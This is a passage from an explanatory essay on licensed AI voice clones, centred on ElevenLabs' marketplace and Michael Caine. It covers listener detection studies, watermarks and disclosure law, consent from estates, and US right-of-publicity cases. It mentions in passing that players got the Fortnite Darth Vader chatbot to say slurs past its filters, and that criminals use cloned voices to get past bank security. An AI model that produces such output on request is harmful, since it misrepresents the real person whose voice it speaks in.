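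If so much of a voice's value lies in its accent, a clone that softens the accent is a poor copy, even if it sounds perfectly human. Zhou and colleagues found that cloning can soften accents. They recorded 86 non-native English speakers in the United States, from 22 language backgrounds, reading the same short passage, then cloned each voice with three systems, including ElevenLabs' v3 model. 177 listeners who spoke only English rated the originals and clones in mixed order, without being told which was which.

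The clones sounded more like native speakers, more authoritative and more like customer-service staff than the original speakers did. Average warmth rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, and listeners said they would trust the clones more. The voices also became more alike. A simple classifier identified the right speaker out of 43 people 85% of the time with the originals, but only 53% of the time with the clones. Longer voice samples, averaging 37 seconds, did not remove the changes in style.

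Caine's case differs somewhat from those speakers' because Cockney is a well-documented native accent, and ElevenLabs may have trained his clone on far more than 37 seconds of audio. The study still suggests that any error would likely be in the accent, and ElevenLabs warns that instant clones may struggle with accents that were uncommon in the training data. A clone that drifted towards a more standard British accent would undo Caine's choice to build his career on his Cockney accent.

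### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues tested ordinary listeners with ElevenLabs' instant clones, each made from only two short recordings. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not mention AI. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median participant answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so participants weren't calling every pair a match.

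In the other experiment, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. People did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that clones are harder to detect in short scripted advertisements.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, obtained a still stronger result. They cloned 40 voices with ElevenLabs' instant tool, using about four minutes of speech from each person, and played single sentences to 50 British listeners. Participants called 62% of the real recordings human and 58% of the clones. The researchers summarised each listener's ability with a standard measure called d′ ("d prime"):

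d′ = z(real voices called human) − z(clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which corrects for people who say "human" to nearly everything. A d′ of zero means a listener can't tell the difference. The average d′ was 0.10, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Applying the same formula to the averages from Barrington and colleagues gives about 0.7, which is better but still poor.

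The way the clips were prepared may explain part of the gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real recordings and the clones, which took away clues listeners might have used. Answers also depended on what else people heard. Listeners called 62% of the human recordings human when they were mixed with clones, but 81% when the same recordings were mixed with AI voices that had no human original. In a second experiment that combined all three types, listeners judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices to be human. A clone seems to get much of its realism from copying a real person.

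Neither team used famous voices. People know Caine's voice from decades of films, so they might notice a wrong vowel that they would miss in a stranger's. They might also recognize the timbre and stop listening critically. The York and Southampton study of Caine's clone could help settle this. It would also be more current, since Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024 and ElevenLabs has since replaced the model they tested.

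*AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (Acoustical Society of America, 2026) announced a study by researchers at University College London and the University of Roehampton, who found that clones were easier to understand in background noise than the people they copied. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* suggests that this could improve speech devices for people with impairments. Greater clarity would also suit a newsletter that people play in the car. However, in another study publicised by the Acoustical Society of America, a team recorded 12 speakers, six of them with healthy voices, and found that cloning still struggled to reproduce rough, strained or breathy voices. The sample is small, but the finding matters for any actor whose voice has roughened with age or illness.

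In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them any better at identifying it. For now, most people will know they are hearing a clone only if someone tells them, though the researchers hope that more specialised training could make use of the change in brain response.

### Labels, watermarks and disclosure rules

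The simplest way to tell listeners that a voice is AI-generated is a label, either spoken at the start or written beside the recording. A spoken label stays in the recording unless someone cuts it out. Written labels work badly for audio, because someone who hears a clip on the radio or from a friend never sees them. Even in ElevenLabs' own app, a listener could miss the written label for the *Odyssey*, because the catalogue entry credits the recording to Caine and mentions AI only further down.

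A watermark is harder to remove. It is a faint pattern, added by the software that generates the speech, that people can't hear but a matching program can detect. Resemble AI builds one called PerTh into its five-second cloning model, and The Decoder suggests that regulated companies could use it to verify that speech is AI-generated. But a watermark can identify only audio from systems that add one. Resemble AI's model is also free, and its licence allows changes, so a skilled user could try to remove the watermarking. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can also damage a watermark.

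Detection tools look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so they don't depend on anyone's cooperation. But they can miss generated audio. In the 2024 Biden robocall case, ElevenLabs' detector didn't recognize the company's own audio until another firm had cleaned up the recording.

EU law now requires some disclosure. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on sale more time to add this marking. Eleven v4 came out after the August date, so it would probably not qualify for the extension, though ElevenLabs' older models might.

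Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to tell the audience that it is artificial, even if the person imitated has consented. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic. An advertisement in Caine's licensed voice would probably need a disclosure if it ran in France. McConaughey's newsletter would probably need one too if he aimed it at listeners in Spain, because the Act can apply to AI users outside the EU when people inside it receive the output. For evidently artistic or fictional works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

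A New York law on "synthetic performers" in advertising took effect in June 2026. Anyone who knowingly puts such a performer in an advertisement must disclose it conspicuously or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law covers only AI-made performers whom the audience would not recognise as any identifiable real performer, so it excludes Caine's clone. It also exempts audio-only advertisements and the use of AI solely to translate a human performer's words. This law therefore doesn't require an advertiser to tell radio listeners that the Michael Caine they are hearing is a clone.

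## How the marketplace obtains consent, and what consent leaves open

ElevenLabs presents the Iconic Marketplace, where the rights holder decides on each request, as the ethical way to license a famous voice. That description is mostly fair for a living actor who pays attention to the requests. But most of the people in the catalogue are dead, and many died long before anyone could clone a voice, so someone else had to consent for them.

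### From request to recording

A client (a business, studio, agency or independent creator) picks a voice from the catalogue and submits a request describing the project's format, purpose, audience and intended use. The rights holder reviews the request and can turn it down. According to ElevenLabs, the decision depends on factors such as the project's content, its fit with the brand, and the talent's availability. Availability can matter even for a synthetic voice, because the rights holder may have promised the voice to a competitor of the client. If the rights holder approves the request, the client and the rights holder sign a separate licence for that project.

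PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* reports that every commercial use needs approval and signed terms before anyone generates audio. Some requests go through quickly, but ElevenLabs warns that those involving high-profile talent or complicated uses can take several weeks or longer.

ElevenLabs' role is less clear. At the launch, The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* described the company as an intermediary that handles the licensing agreements. ElevenLabs says the client and the rights holder make an agreement, after which ElevenLabs "may facilitate" the project. If a client misused Caine's voice, he could presumably complain that the client had broken the licence, but it isn't public whether ElevenLabs would owe him anything.

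Each licence is supposed to define the use, the territory and the period, but ElevenLabs sets no particular limits and leaves everything else to the two sides. They have to agree on the fee, who checks the finished recording and whether the client may edit it. Where the law doesn't already require disclosure, they may also have to decide whether to tell listeners that the voice is a clone.

Suppose a Scottish raincoat maker wants Caine for a 30-second radio advertisement. Its request says the advertisement is for listeners over 50 and will run in Britain and Ireland for eight weeks from 1 October. ElevenLabs' list of what a request should describe doesn't mention a script, so a careful representative would have to ask for one. The draft ends, "I've worn mine for years. Never let me down." Caine's representative would probably object to that line, because Caine has never owned the coat. They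 agree on "I've stood about in the rain on a lot of film sets. I know a good coat when I see one," and sign a licence for that script, in those two countries, for those eight weeks. The raincoat maker then generates several readings and broadcasts the best.

In December the company has coats left over. It wants to run the advertisement in Canada and add "half price until Sunday". The licence covers neither change, so the company should ask again. If Caine had recorded the advertisement himself, the company would have to ask, because it would need him to record the new words, but with a clone an employee could type them. ElevenLabs has not said whether its software limits an approved client to the approved script. If it doesn't, Caine depends on the company's honesty, or on somebody in Canada recognising his voice and telling him.

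### Who is in the catalogue

The marketplace opened in November 2025 with 28 voices, all of real people. The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* noted that only four of them were alive: Caine, Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and the Olympic athlete Al Joyner. Radio World's *ElevenLabs Launches AI Voice Licensing Marketplace* predicted that the list would expand rapidly. By 24 November 2026 it had 39 names, but the growth came entirely from toys and game characters, and the number of real people had fallen slightly.

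| | Launch, November 2025 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | 4 | 4 |
| Dead people | 24 | 22 |
| Hasbro characters | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 28 | 39 |

Thirteen of the launch voices were missing from the later list. They included Minnelli, Joyner, Mark Twain, Alan Turing, Amelia Earhart and Burt Reynolds, whose estate had been among the first four to sign with ElevenLabs. The other seven were Babe Ruth, Ty Cobb, Shoeless Joe Jackson, Jack Dempsey, Rocky Marciano, Jim Thorpe and Johnny Weissmuller, so no athlete from the launch remained. ElevenLabs has not publicly explained the changes.

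Of the eleven people who had joined, two were living, the actor David Hasselhoff and the singer Michael Feinstein. The dead included Bing Crosby, Roger Moore and the comic-book writer Stan Lee, along with several people better known outside the English-speaking world, such as the Cuban singer Celia Cruz and the Brazilian newsreader Cid Moreira.

Only rights holders can supply a voice to the marketplace, though anyone can suggest a name. The Independent quoted ElevenLabs describing these rights holders as "verified, iconic talent and IP [intellectual property] owners". ElevenLabs hasn't published how it verifies them. Many of the dead people's voices come through agencies such as CMG Worldwide.

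Stan Lee Universe, a joint venture of Genius Brands International and POW! Entertainment, controls Stan Lee's name, voice and likeness, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs is bringing Stan Lee back from the dead*. ElevenLabs ended its announcement of the Lee deal with a notice that all three are the venture's property.

For the Hasbro characters, an actor consents to the making of the voice, and Hasbro consents to each use of it. According to ElevenLabs' *Bringing Hasbro's most iconic characters to life*, Hasbro brought original actors into the studio, cast some new voices and searched its archives. One of the original actors is Frank Welker, who has voiced the Transformers villain Megatron since 1984. Hasbro reviews every deal. Its studio for interactive characters, Sixth Wall, pays the performers and uses only authorised recordings, according to Spielwarenmesse's *Hasbro launched Sixth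 Wall*. It isn't public whether Welker could refuse an advertisement that Hasbro wanted Megatron to do.

### The argument from consent

ElevenLabs bases its ethical case for the marketplace on permission. It says that rights holders supply every voice and that the talent or the estate approves every use. When it announced Caine's deal, ElevenLabs said its work with agencies was rooted in "respect, consent, and creative authenticity". CMG Worldwide's representative spoke of stories that "honor history while embracing the future". In CMG Worldwide's *AI Firm ElevenLabs Sets Audio Reader Pact* (2024), the firm's marketing chief, Tina Xavie, had already cited the first estate voices as an example of an authorised deal that paid properly for a celebrity's voice. CMG presumably earns money when its clients' voices sell, so it isn't neutral, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

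For consent to make a voice clone ethical, four things have to be true:

1. The right person gives permission.
2. That person knows what they are agreeing to.
3. The permission covers the actual use.
4. The use wrongs nobody else.

The invented raincoat advertisement does fairly well on all four. Caine has spent his career speaking other people's lines for money, and he or his representative sees these lines beforehand. The licence names the script. Any wrong would be to other people, such as a voice actor who loses the job or a listener who assumes Caine recorded the words himself.

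In TechRadar's *Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have licensed their voices to AI*, which wrongly dates Caine's deal to March 2026, Becca Caddy is most concerned about the listener. Caddy argues that people have trusted Caine's voice for decades, and that even with his permission, a company can use that trust to say things he never said. One reply is that advertisements have always worked this way. Few people think an actor in a coffee commercial wrote the script, or even drinks the coffee. A spoken notice that the voice is AI would remove much of the remaining deception.

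The reply is weaker when applied to another of Caddy's examples, a chatbot that talks to customers in Caine's voice. A chatbot generates its sentences during each conversation, so Caine could approve the project without seeing any of the words it would say.

Caddy also objects to the comparison that defenders of licensing tend to make. Radio World, for instance, argues that performers and estates must either license their voices or fight infringement after it happens, and that licensing is better because it brings income and control. Caddy calls "better than the worst case" a low bar. Her argument is stronger, because licensed clones would be an improvement on pirated ones only if they replaced them. An actor who signs a licence gets paid for the official clone but still has to fight the unofficial ones.

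For dead celebrities, the dispute is over whether anyone entitled to consent did so. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, complained that the first estate voices turned them into "vocal puppets to be played with". In *ElevenLabs' Latest Release Highlights the Issue of Digital Necromancy*, published by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, she objected to the lack of consent, the appropriation of something as personal as a voice, and the ease of misleading people about what a well-loved figure said.

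ElevenLabs can answer that the estates did consent, and the American actors' union accepts that kind of consent. SAG-AFTRA (2024) has an agreement with Ethovox, a company building an AI voice model, which requires written permission from each performer or, if the performer has died, from the estate. But the agreement settles only who may sign, and an heir with that right could still consent to something the performer would have hated.

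### Turing, Twain and Edison

Alan Turing thought harder than almost anyone of his time about machines that could pass for people, and in 1950 he proposed a famous test of machine intelligence. A talking machine might not have surprised him, but he had no reason to expect that companies would pay to use one that spoke as him. He died in 1954 without having agreed to any such use.

A more basic problem with Turing's case is that no recording of his voice is known to exist, according to *Computer Memories of Alan Turing* (Lean, 2014), an article for the British Library. The BBC broadcast his talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" in May 1951 and repeated it that July. He refused to sit with his mother while she listened to the first broadcast, but he brought himself to hear the repeat.

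Mark Twain is in the same position. In *Mark Twain Sort of Speaks to Us*, McKee (2014), a librarian at the Library of Congress, describes three occasions on which Twain made recordings. In 1891 he dictated part of a novella onto four dozen wax cylinders before giving up, complaining that "you can't write literature with it". None of his recordings is known to survive. The closest thing is an impression that the actor William Gillette, a friend of Twain's, performed for Harvard students in 1934. Hal Holbrook, an actor famous for playing Twain, at first mistook a recording of it for Twain.

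The Decoder nevertheless reported that the marketplace's Turing and Twain voices came from archival recordings, and PYMNTS reported the same of Twain and Edison. This is plausible for Edison, since recordings of his voice survive. For Turing and Twain, it would mean that ElevenLabs had found recordings unknown to two national libraries. The company probably built these two voices from something else, perhaps an actor's performance, but it hasn't said. An heir can permit the use of Twain's name but has no recording of his voice to license, so a client who hired "Mark Twain" would be paying for someone's idea of how he sounded.

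A living actor may also have a claim if a recreated voice sounds like theirs. In 2024 Genius Group announced an AI version of Alan Turing as its "chief AI officer", in a promotion unconnected with the marketplace. According to Dataconomy's *AI technology brings Alan Turing back to life* (2024), the chatbot sounded rather like Benedict Cumberbatch, who played Turing in a 2014 film. It was unclear whether Turing's family or Cumberbatch had agreed. When a dead person's voice is lost, a copy is likely to end up sounding like a living actor, and then permission from the dead person's heirs isn't enough.

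Edison at least left some evidence of what he thought about advertising. The Thomas A. Edison Papers record that in 1879 a businessman, Francis W. Jacobs, acquired the rights to manufacture Edison Polyform, a patent medicine linked to Edison. A later company sold it with Edison's picture on the carton. Edison sued in New Jersey, and in 1907 the judge barred the company from using his face, according to the Philadelphia Public Ledger's *Man's Face Is His Property* (1907). According to a 1914 court opinion reproduced by Hall Approved, a New York lawyer wrote to Edison in 1912 about a client who had been offered a one-third interest in the formula, with the right to sell it under the same certificate.

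The dispute shows how permission for one use may not cover another, since the right to make the medicine didn't include the right to advertise it with Edison's face. It is weaker evidence of what he would think of the marketplace, because he was objecting to a company that used him without permission. He was a businessman as well as an inventor, and might have been happy to sell his voice for the right price.

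### When an heir says yes

Families have licensed dead stars' likenesses for decades, and those deals give some idea of how heirs decide. When Salon (1997) asked several families how they justified the deals, most said they would accept only work that the star would have wanted. Nobody can check whether an heir has followed this rule, and the heir usually gets the fee.

Relatives also commonly disagree. Fred Astaire's widow let the makers of Dirt Devil vacuum cleaners edit footage of him dancing so that he seemed to dance with their products. His daughter, Ava McKenzie, wrote to the manufacturer that she was saddened that "he was sold to the devil". If the question is what Astaire would have wanted, two women who knew him well gave opposite answers, and the widow's counted because she controlled the rights.

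Lucille Ball's daughter, Lucie Arnaz, was more direct about why she let the California Lottery use her parents in an advertisement: "Money. That's really the bottom line." But she ruled out toilet paper. Her standard was whether the advertisement was respectable, which an outsider can at least judge.

Bruce Lee is a harder case because his habits were well known. Time's *Bruce Lee Controversially Resurrected for Johnnie Walker Ad* noted that he stayed away from alcohol, yet in 2013 the whisky brand put a digital copy of his face on another actor. The makers had consulted his daughter Shannon, who said in *It's a tribute, not an ad, says Bruce Lee's daughter* that the film was a tribute sponsored by an alcohol brand. The tribute may well have been sincere, but the film also advertised whisky.

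Audrey Hepburn's sons had an easier time defending a chocolate advertisement, saying she had often talked about loving chocolate, according to The Independent's *Why Robin Williams safeguarded himself*. Her remarks are decent evidence that she liked chocolate, but they don't show that she would have agreed to advertise it.

Most people believe an heir can harm the dead by misjudging them, even though the dead can't be embarrassed. They follow a parent's wishes about a funeral, and they would think badly of someone who ignored a will because its author would never find out. The argument that a misjudgment harms nobody has some force for people who died long ago and left no instructions, since nobody alive knows what they wanted.

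A voice clone makes an heir's decision more serious. The film critic Roger Ebert told Salon that selling a dead star's image might be within an estate's rights, but that recycling the star's actual performances in commercials was shameful. His complaint doesn't strictly apply to a clone, which creates a new performance instead of reusing an old one. But the heir then has to consider what the star should say, which Astaire's widow never had to do. Arnaz anticipated this problem in 1997, when she compared digital actors to the hydrogen bomb and said that they could make her parents talk to children about education, or put them in pornography.

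A performer can settle much of this in advance. Robin Williams left the rights to his image to a charitable foundation and barred its use until 25 years after his death, which CBS News' *Robin Williams restricted use of his image for 25 years* puts at August 2039 at the earliest. An heir who follows such an instruction doesn't have to guess what the performer wanted. Most of the dead people in the catalogue had no reason to write one about voice clones, and where they left no instructions about advertising at all, heirs who consent are guessing what they would have wanted.

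### A clone that outlasts its actor

James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, did have a chance to decide. Before he died in 2024, he agreed to let the *Star Wars* studio Lucasfilm use his archive recordings in future projects. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in Jones's cloned voice. A Google language model generated Vader's replies and an ElevenLabs model produced the audio, according to *Why Did Darth Vader's Voice in Fortnite Lead to AI-Related Labor Complaint?* (Requiroso, 2025). The *Fortnite* character was separate from the marketplace, which didn't exist yet.

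The formal consent was unusually good. Jones had agreed to the use of his recordings, and his family approved the game, saying that he had always wanted fans to keep experiencing the character. Even so, LeBlanc (2025) writes in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games* that players soon got Vader to say curse words and slurs.

Jones's permission arguably didn't cover a game character that answers millions of strangers, even if its voice comes from his old recordings. Someone who agrees to the use of such recordings in future projects would probably picture new films or series, with scripts that a studio had approved. His family knew about the game, so they could consent to it in a way he couldn't. But they couldn't approve the individual sentences either, because no one had written them yet.

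SAG-AFTRA welcomed estates' control over replicas, but complained to the US labour board that the game's makers had replaced union work without notice or bargaining. It was concerned partly for actors who used to imitate Jones's Vader in video games. Consent from Jones's family doesn't settle their complaint, because it is about competition.

Caine may face a slower version of the same problem. ElevenLabs has already replaced the speech model that was its newest when he signed. Future models may hold conversations in his voice or act in ways he didn't consider in 2025. While he is alive, he can review each new request and change his mind about what he will accept. After his death, someone else would have to work out whether his permission covers a new kind of product, if the agreement continues at all.

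An agreement could reduce the guesswork by listing the kinds of products the actor accepts and requiring fresh consent for anything else. It could also specify who decides after the actor's death and by what standard. Caine's agreement may already do all this.

### Approving a project or permitting any text

ElevenLabs' claim that the talent or the estate approves every use fits the marketplace but not the company's own reading app, where the permission is general. Domus' *New AI raises the voices of famous dead actors from the dead* (2024) noted that the app accepts newsletters. A subscriber to McConaughey's newsletter could therefore have Caine's clone read it aloud without either man's knowledge.

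The rights holders have kept some control. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* reported that the estates had made sure the technology wouldn't read inappropriate text, so Garland's clone would not swear. A filter like this can catch rude words but is much less likely to catch a political essay that Garland would have detested, since nothing in the wording marks it as unsuitable. The *Fortnite* case suggests that people will enjoy looking for gaps in such filters.

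Blanket permission still seems reasonable in the app. The listener picks the text, knows that Garland didn't record it, and usually listens alone. Chaz Rainey of Stan Lee Universe said that fans had always heard Lee's words in his voice when they read his comics, and an app that reads to one person is fairly close to that. It is hard to identify anyone who is harmed if Lee's clone reads someone a book that he would have found dull.

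Once other people can hear the result, they may think the star meant the words, because they don't know who chose them. This is the misrepresentation that worried Raicu. An estate's consent can't fix it, because the listener is the one misled. So it makes sense that ElevenLabs asks for approval of each project in the marketplace but not of each text in the app, as long as the audio stays in the app.

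A public chatbot falls between these two arrangements. The client would apply through the marketplace and the rights holder would approve the project, but the audience would supply half of every conversation. Hasbro addresses this by licensing behaviour as well as sound. Its terms govern how a character "thinks, speaks, and interacts", and the company has a big advantage in writing them because it owns the character and can decide what Optimus Prime would never say. A real person is the only one with that authority over their own opinions, so an actor who wanted his clone to chat with the public would have to write down his own limits and rely on the software to keep to them.

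### Voices outside the catalogue

A licence binds only those who sign it, such as the raincoat maker. The marketplace cannot enforce its terms against a fraudster, a troll or a careless advertiser who clones Caine's voice with free software. Caine's options against them depend on the law and on the platforms that carry the clips.

Radio World cites Steve Harvey, the American television host, whose team constantly works to take down dozens of unauthorised clones of his voice. If Harvey joined the marketplace, honest companies could license his voice there, but the clones his team tries to remove are made by people who aren't seeking a licence.

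The marketplace does even less for people who aren't famous. It takes only well-known voices, and advertisers wouldn't hire other people's voices from it anyway, but criminals may still want to clone them. PYMNTS describes how a criminal could clone an executive's voice to authorise a bank transfer, or a customer's to get past a bank's telephone security. Its research arm found that 58% of companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue had encountered an AI-generated document or a deepfake attack in the past year. That figure includes forged documents as well as fake voices, so it overstates the voice problem.

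ElevenLabs' blocklist and bans can protect someone who has never signed a licence, but only within the company's own software. Protection for a voice outside the catalogue, or for Caine's when someone copies it elsewhere, depends largely on what a court would do.

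## What legal right a voice licence rests on

Copyright protects recordings but not the voice itself. The owner of a Michael Caine film can stop people from copying its soundtrack. But if the hypothetical raincoat maker bypassed the marketplace, cloned Caine's voice with free software and used the clone to advertise its coats, the advertisement would contain no sound from any film. Caine also usually wouldn't own the film recordings.

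A client who licenses Caine's voice pays partly for access to a good clone, but presumably mostly for his agreement not to sue over the use of his identity. That agreement is worth money only where he could sue and win.

The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a sound recording control over the actual sounds in it, but explicitly allows anyone to make a separate recording that imitates them, however closely. Congress adopted this rule in the 1970s, when human performers did the imitating. In the United States, protection against imitation comes mainly from the right of publicity, a right under state law to control the commercial use of one's identity. Most states recognise it in some form, though they differ on whether it covers voices and whether it lasts after death. Lawsuits by two singers who had refused to appear in advertisements did the most to establish that it can cover a voice.

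### Midler and Waits

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted songs from the 1970s for a series of car commercials. It asked Bette Midler, through her manager, to sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded, and the manager said no. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, a former backing singer for Midler, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had permission to use the song, so nobody had infringed a copyright.

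Midler lost at first, but in 1988 a federal appeals court in California ruled for her in *Midler v. Ford*. It held that a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product has taken something that belongs to the singer. A jury later awarded her $400,000 against the agency.

The court said it was not forbidding every imitation of a voice in advertising. The voice must be distinctive and widely known, and the imitation must be deliberate and done to sell a product. A defendant can dispute each of these conditions. The court also found that California's publicity statute didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own, so she won under judge-made law instead. A voice clone also raises the question of whose voice is being used, since one could argue that the voice in the advertisement belongs to the software.

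Tom Waits had a stronger case on the facts. He had a gravelly voice and a publicly stated policy of never doing commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay's advertising agency wrote a radio advertisement for a new flavour of Doritos in the style of his song "Step Right Up", which makes fun of salesmen. It hired Stephen Carter, a Texan musician who had performed Waits's songs for years, to sing it. The agency knew about the Midler ruling and asked a lawyer about the risk. As a precaution, it also had Carter record a version that sounded less like Waits, but Frito-Lay chose the closer imitation.

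A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the same appeals court upheld both in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Of the compensation, $100,000 was for the market value of his services, and the rest was for his hurt feelings and the damage to his reputation. Waits wouldn't have sold Frito-Lay and its agency a licence, and they had to pay more than 20 times what the jury thought one was worth.

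Waits also won on false endorsement, a federal claim that a use misleads buyers into thinking a person backs a product. The appeals court struck out the $100,000 award for that claim because it compensated him twice for the same loss, but false endorsement is still a separate claim with a different purpose (see table).

| | Copyright in a recording | Right of publicity | False endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
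| Source in the US | Federal law | State law | Federal law |
| What it protects | The recorded sounds | A person's identity, often including the voice | Buyers' beliefs about who backs a product |
| Who can usually sue | The recording's owner, such as a studio | The person and, in many states, the heirs | The person who seems to back the product |
| What they have to prove | Copying of the recording | Commercial use without consent | That buyers are likely to be misled |
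| New sentences in a cloned voice | Generally not covered | Covered where state law protects voices | Covered if they imply support |

If the raincoat maker's advertisement ended with "This was not Michael Caine", the false endorsement claim would be much weaker. The publicity claim could survive, because the company would still have used his identity to sell coats. Registering a trademark, as McConaughey has done, is a separate legal route.

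### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Unlike Midler and Waits, who were stars, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are working voice actors in New York. Their suit against the text-to-speech company Lovo tested what the law offers people whose voices are familiar but whose names are mostly unknown.

According to their complaint, strangers hired them through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In October 2019 a client asked Sage for test scripts for radio advertisements and told her that nobody outside the company would hear them. The actors say this client was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. In May 2020 another client, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, asked Lehrman for recordings for internal academic research. At Lehrman's request, the client guaranteed not to use them for anything else. Lovo paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

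In July 2023 the actors Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast about the entertainment industry that Lehrman seemed to be narrating. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo replied that it had permission for both voices and that few people had used them.

The actors sued Lovo in May 2024. On 10 July 2025, federal judge J. Paul Oetken decided which claims could go ahead (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge has to assume the complaint is true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Lovo did what the actors allege.

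| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A clone can count as use of a person's voice |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright: Sage's recording in Lovo's promotions | Survived | Lovo played part of the recording itself |
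| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, but the actors could rewrite it | The complaint didn't explain what training involves |
| Copyright: what the clones say | Dismissed | New speech imitates the recordings without copying them |
| False endorsement | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not their brand |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
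| Fraud | Dismissed | It mostly repeated the contract claim |

Under the copyright rulings, Sage can sue over a snippet of her real recording that Lovo played to investors. But neither actor can sue in copyright over the sentences the clones produced afterwards, which were what Lovo was selling.

Oetken rejected the actors' false endorsement claim, though he disagreed with Lovo that the law protects only images or only celebrities. To be protected, a voice has to identify where a product comes from, as a brand name does, and the actors' clients were buying the voice itself. The judge compared the case to an older one about the baseball player Babe Ruth, whose voice was in ElevenLabs' marketplace at its launch. Ruth's daughters lost a suit over photographs of him in a calendar because the pictures showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

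On that reasoning, an unlicensed advertisement in Caine's voice looks like false endorsement because it uses his reputation to sell something else. An unlicensed audiobook in his voice is a harder case because his voice would be much of the content.

Oetken also worried about people who naturally sound alike. Trademark infringement doesn't require deliberate copying, so if every voice were a trademark, Lehrman could sue a newcomer whose voice happened to resemble his.

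The actors' best claim came from sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, an old privacy statute that forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the statute must exclude digital replicas of living people because the state had added a rule about replicas of dead people in 2021. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the same statute, and he saw no good reason to treat "voice" more narrowly. He also found it irrelevant that Lovo sold the voices under invented names.

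The statute's one-year time limit normally runs from first publication. But customers keep making new recordings with a clone, and Oetken thought each might count as a fresh publication. This could matter to any actor who discovers a clone years after a company made it.

The opinion's discussion of Lovo's subscribers is probably its most important part for companies that use voice clones. Lovo had told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights, but Oetken wrote that they could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law because the actors hadn't consented. A software company's promise doesn't replace consent from the person whose voice it is, which is a good practical reason to pay for a marketplace licence even when free software could produce similar audio.

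This was one trial judge's ruling on a preliminary motion, and other courts don't have to follow it. The case may never get much further. The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. That September, Lovo moved to dismiss the rewritten training claim (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which winds a company up. Oetken paused the suit on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on that motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo put its assets at $245,224, so the actors might not get much even if they won completely.

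### Vacker v. ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs faced a similar suit in August 2024, when the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett and the owners of rights in books they had narrated sued it in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that ElevenLabs had used their audiobooks without permission and that two of its standard voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were in effect clones of Vacker and Boyett.

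Besides their publicity rights, the narrators relied on a federal ban on breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works. This was a clever choice because such a claim concerns how a company obtained the recordings, so the narrators wouldn't have to show that anything the clones said later was a copy.

The two sides settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on the allegations or the legal theory behind them. Through the suit, ElevenLabs experienced the legal risk of unlicensed voices before it opened a marketplace for licensed ones.

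### State laws written for AI

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, removes two of the limits in the Midler ruling. It protects everyone's voice, not just famous ones, and it defines a voice to include a simulation, so a defendant can't argue that the sound came from a machine. It also covers software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A general cloning tool like ElevenLabs' would probably not be covered, since people can use it to clone their own voices. The right lasts for ten years after a person's death, and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially.

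Since January 2025, California's AB 2602 has made some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable. It covers terms that let a company use a replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating those rights nor a union contract covering them. A vague clause can therefore still bind an actor whose lawyer negotiated the rights, so the law would rarely help a star of Caine's standing. It is aimed at actors who sign a standard form when they start a job and find out later that it gave away the rights to their voice.

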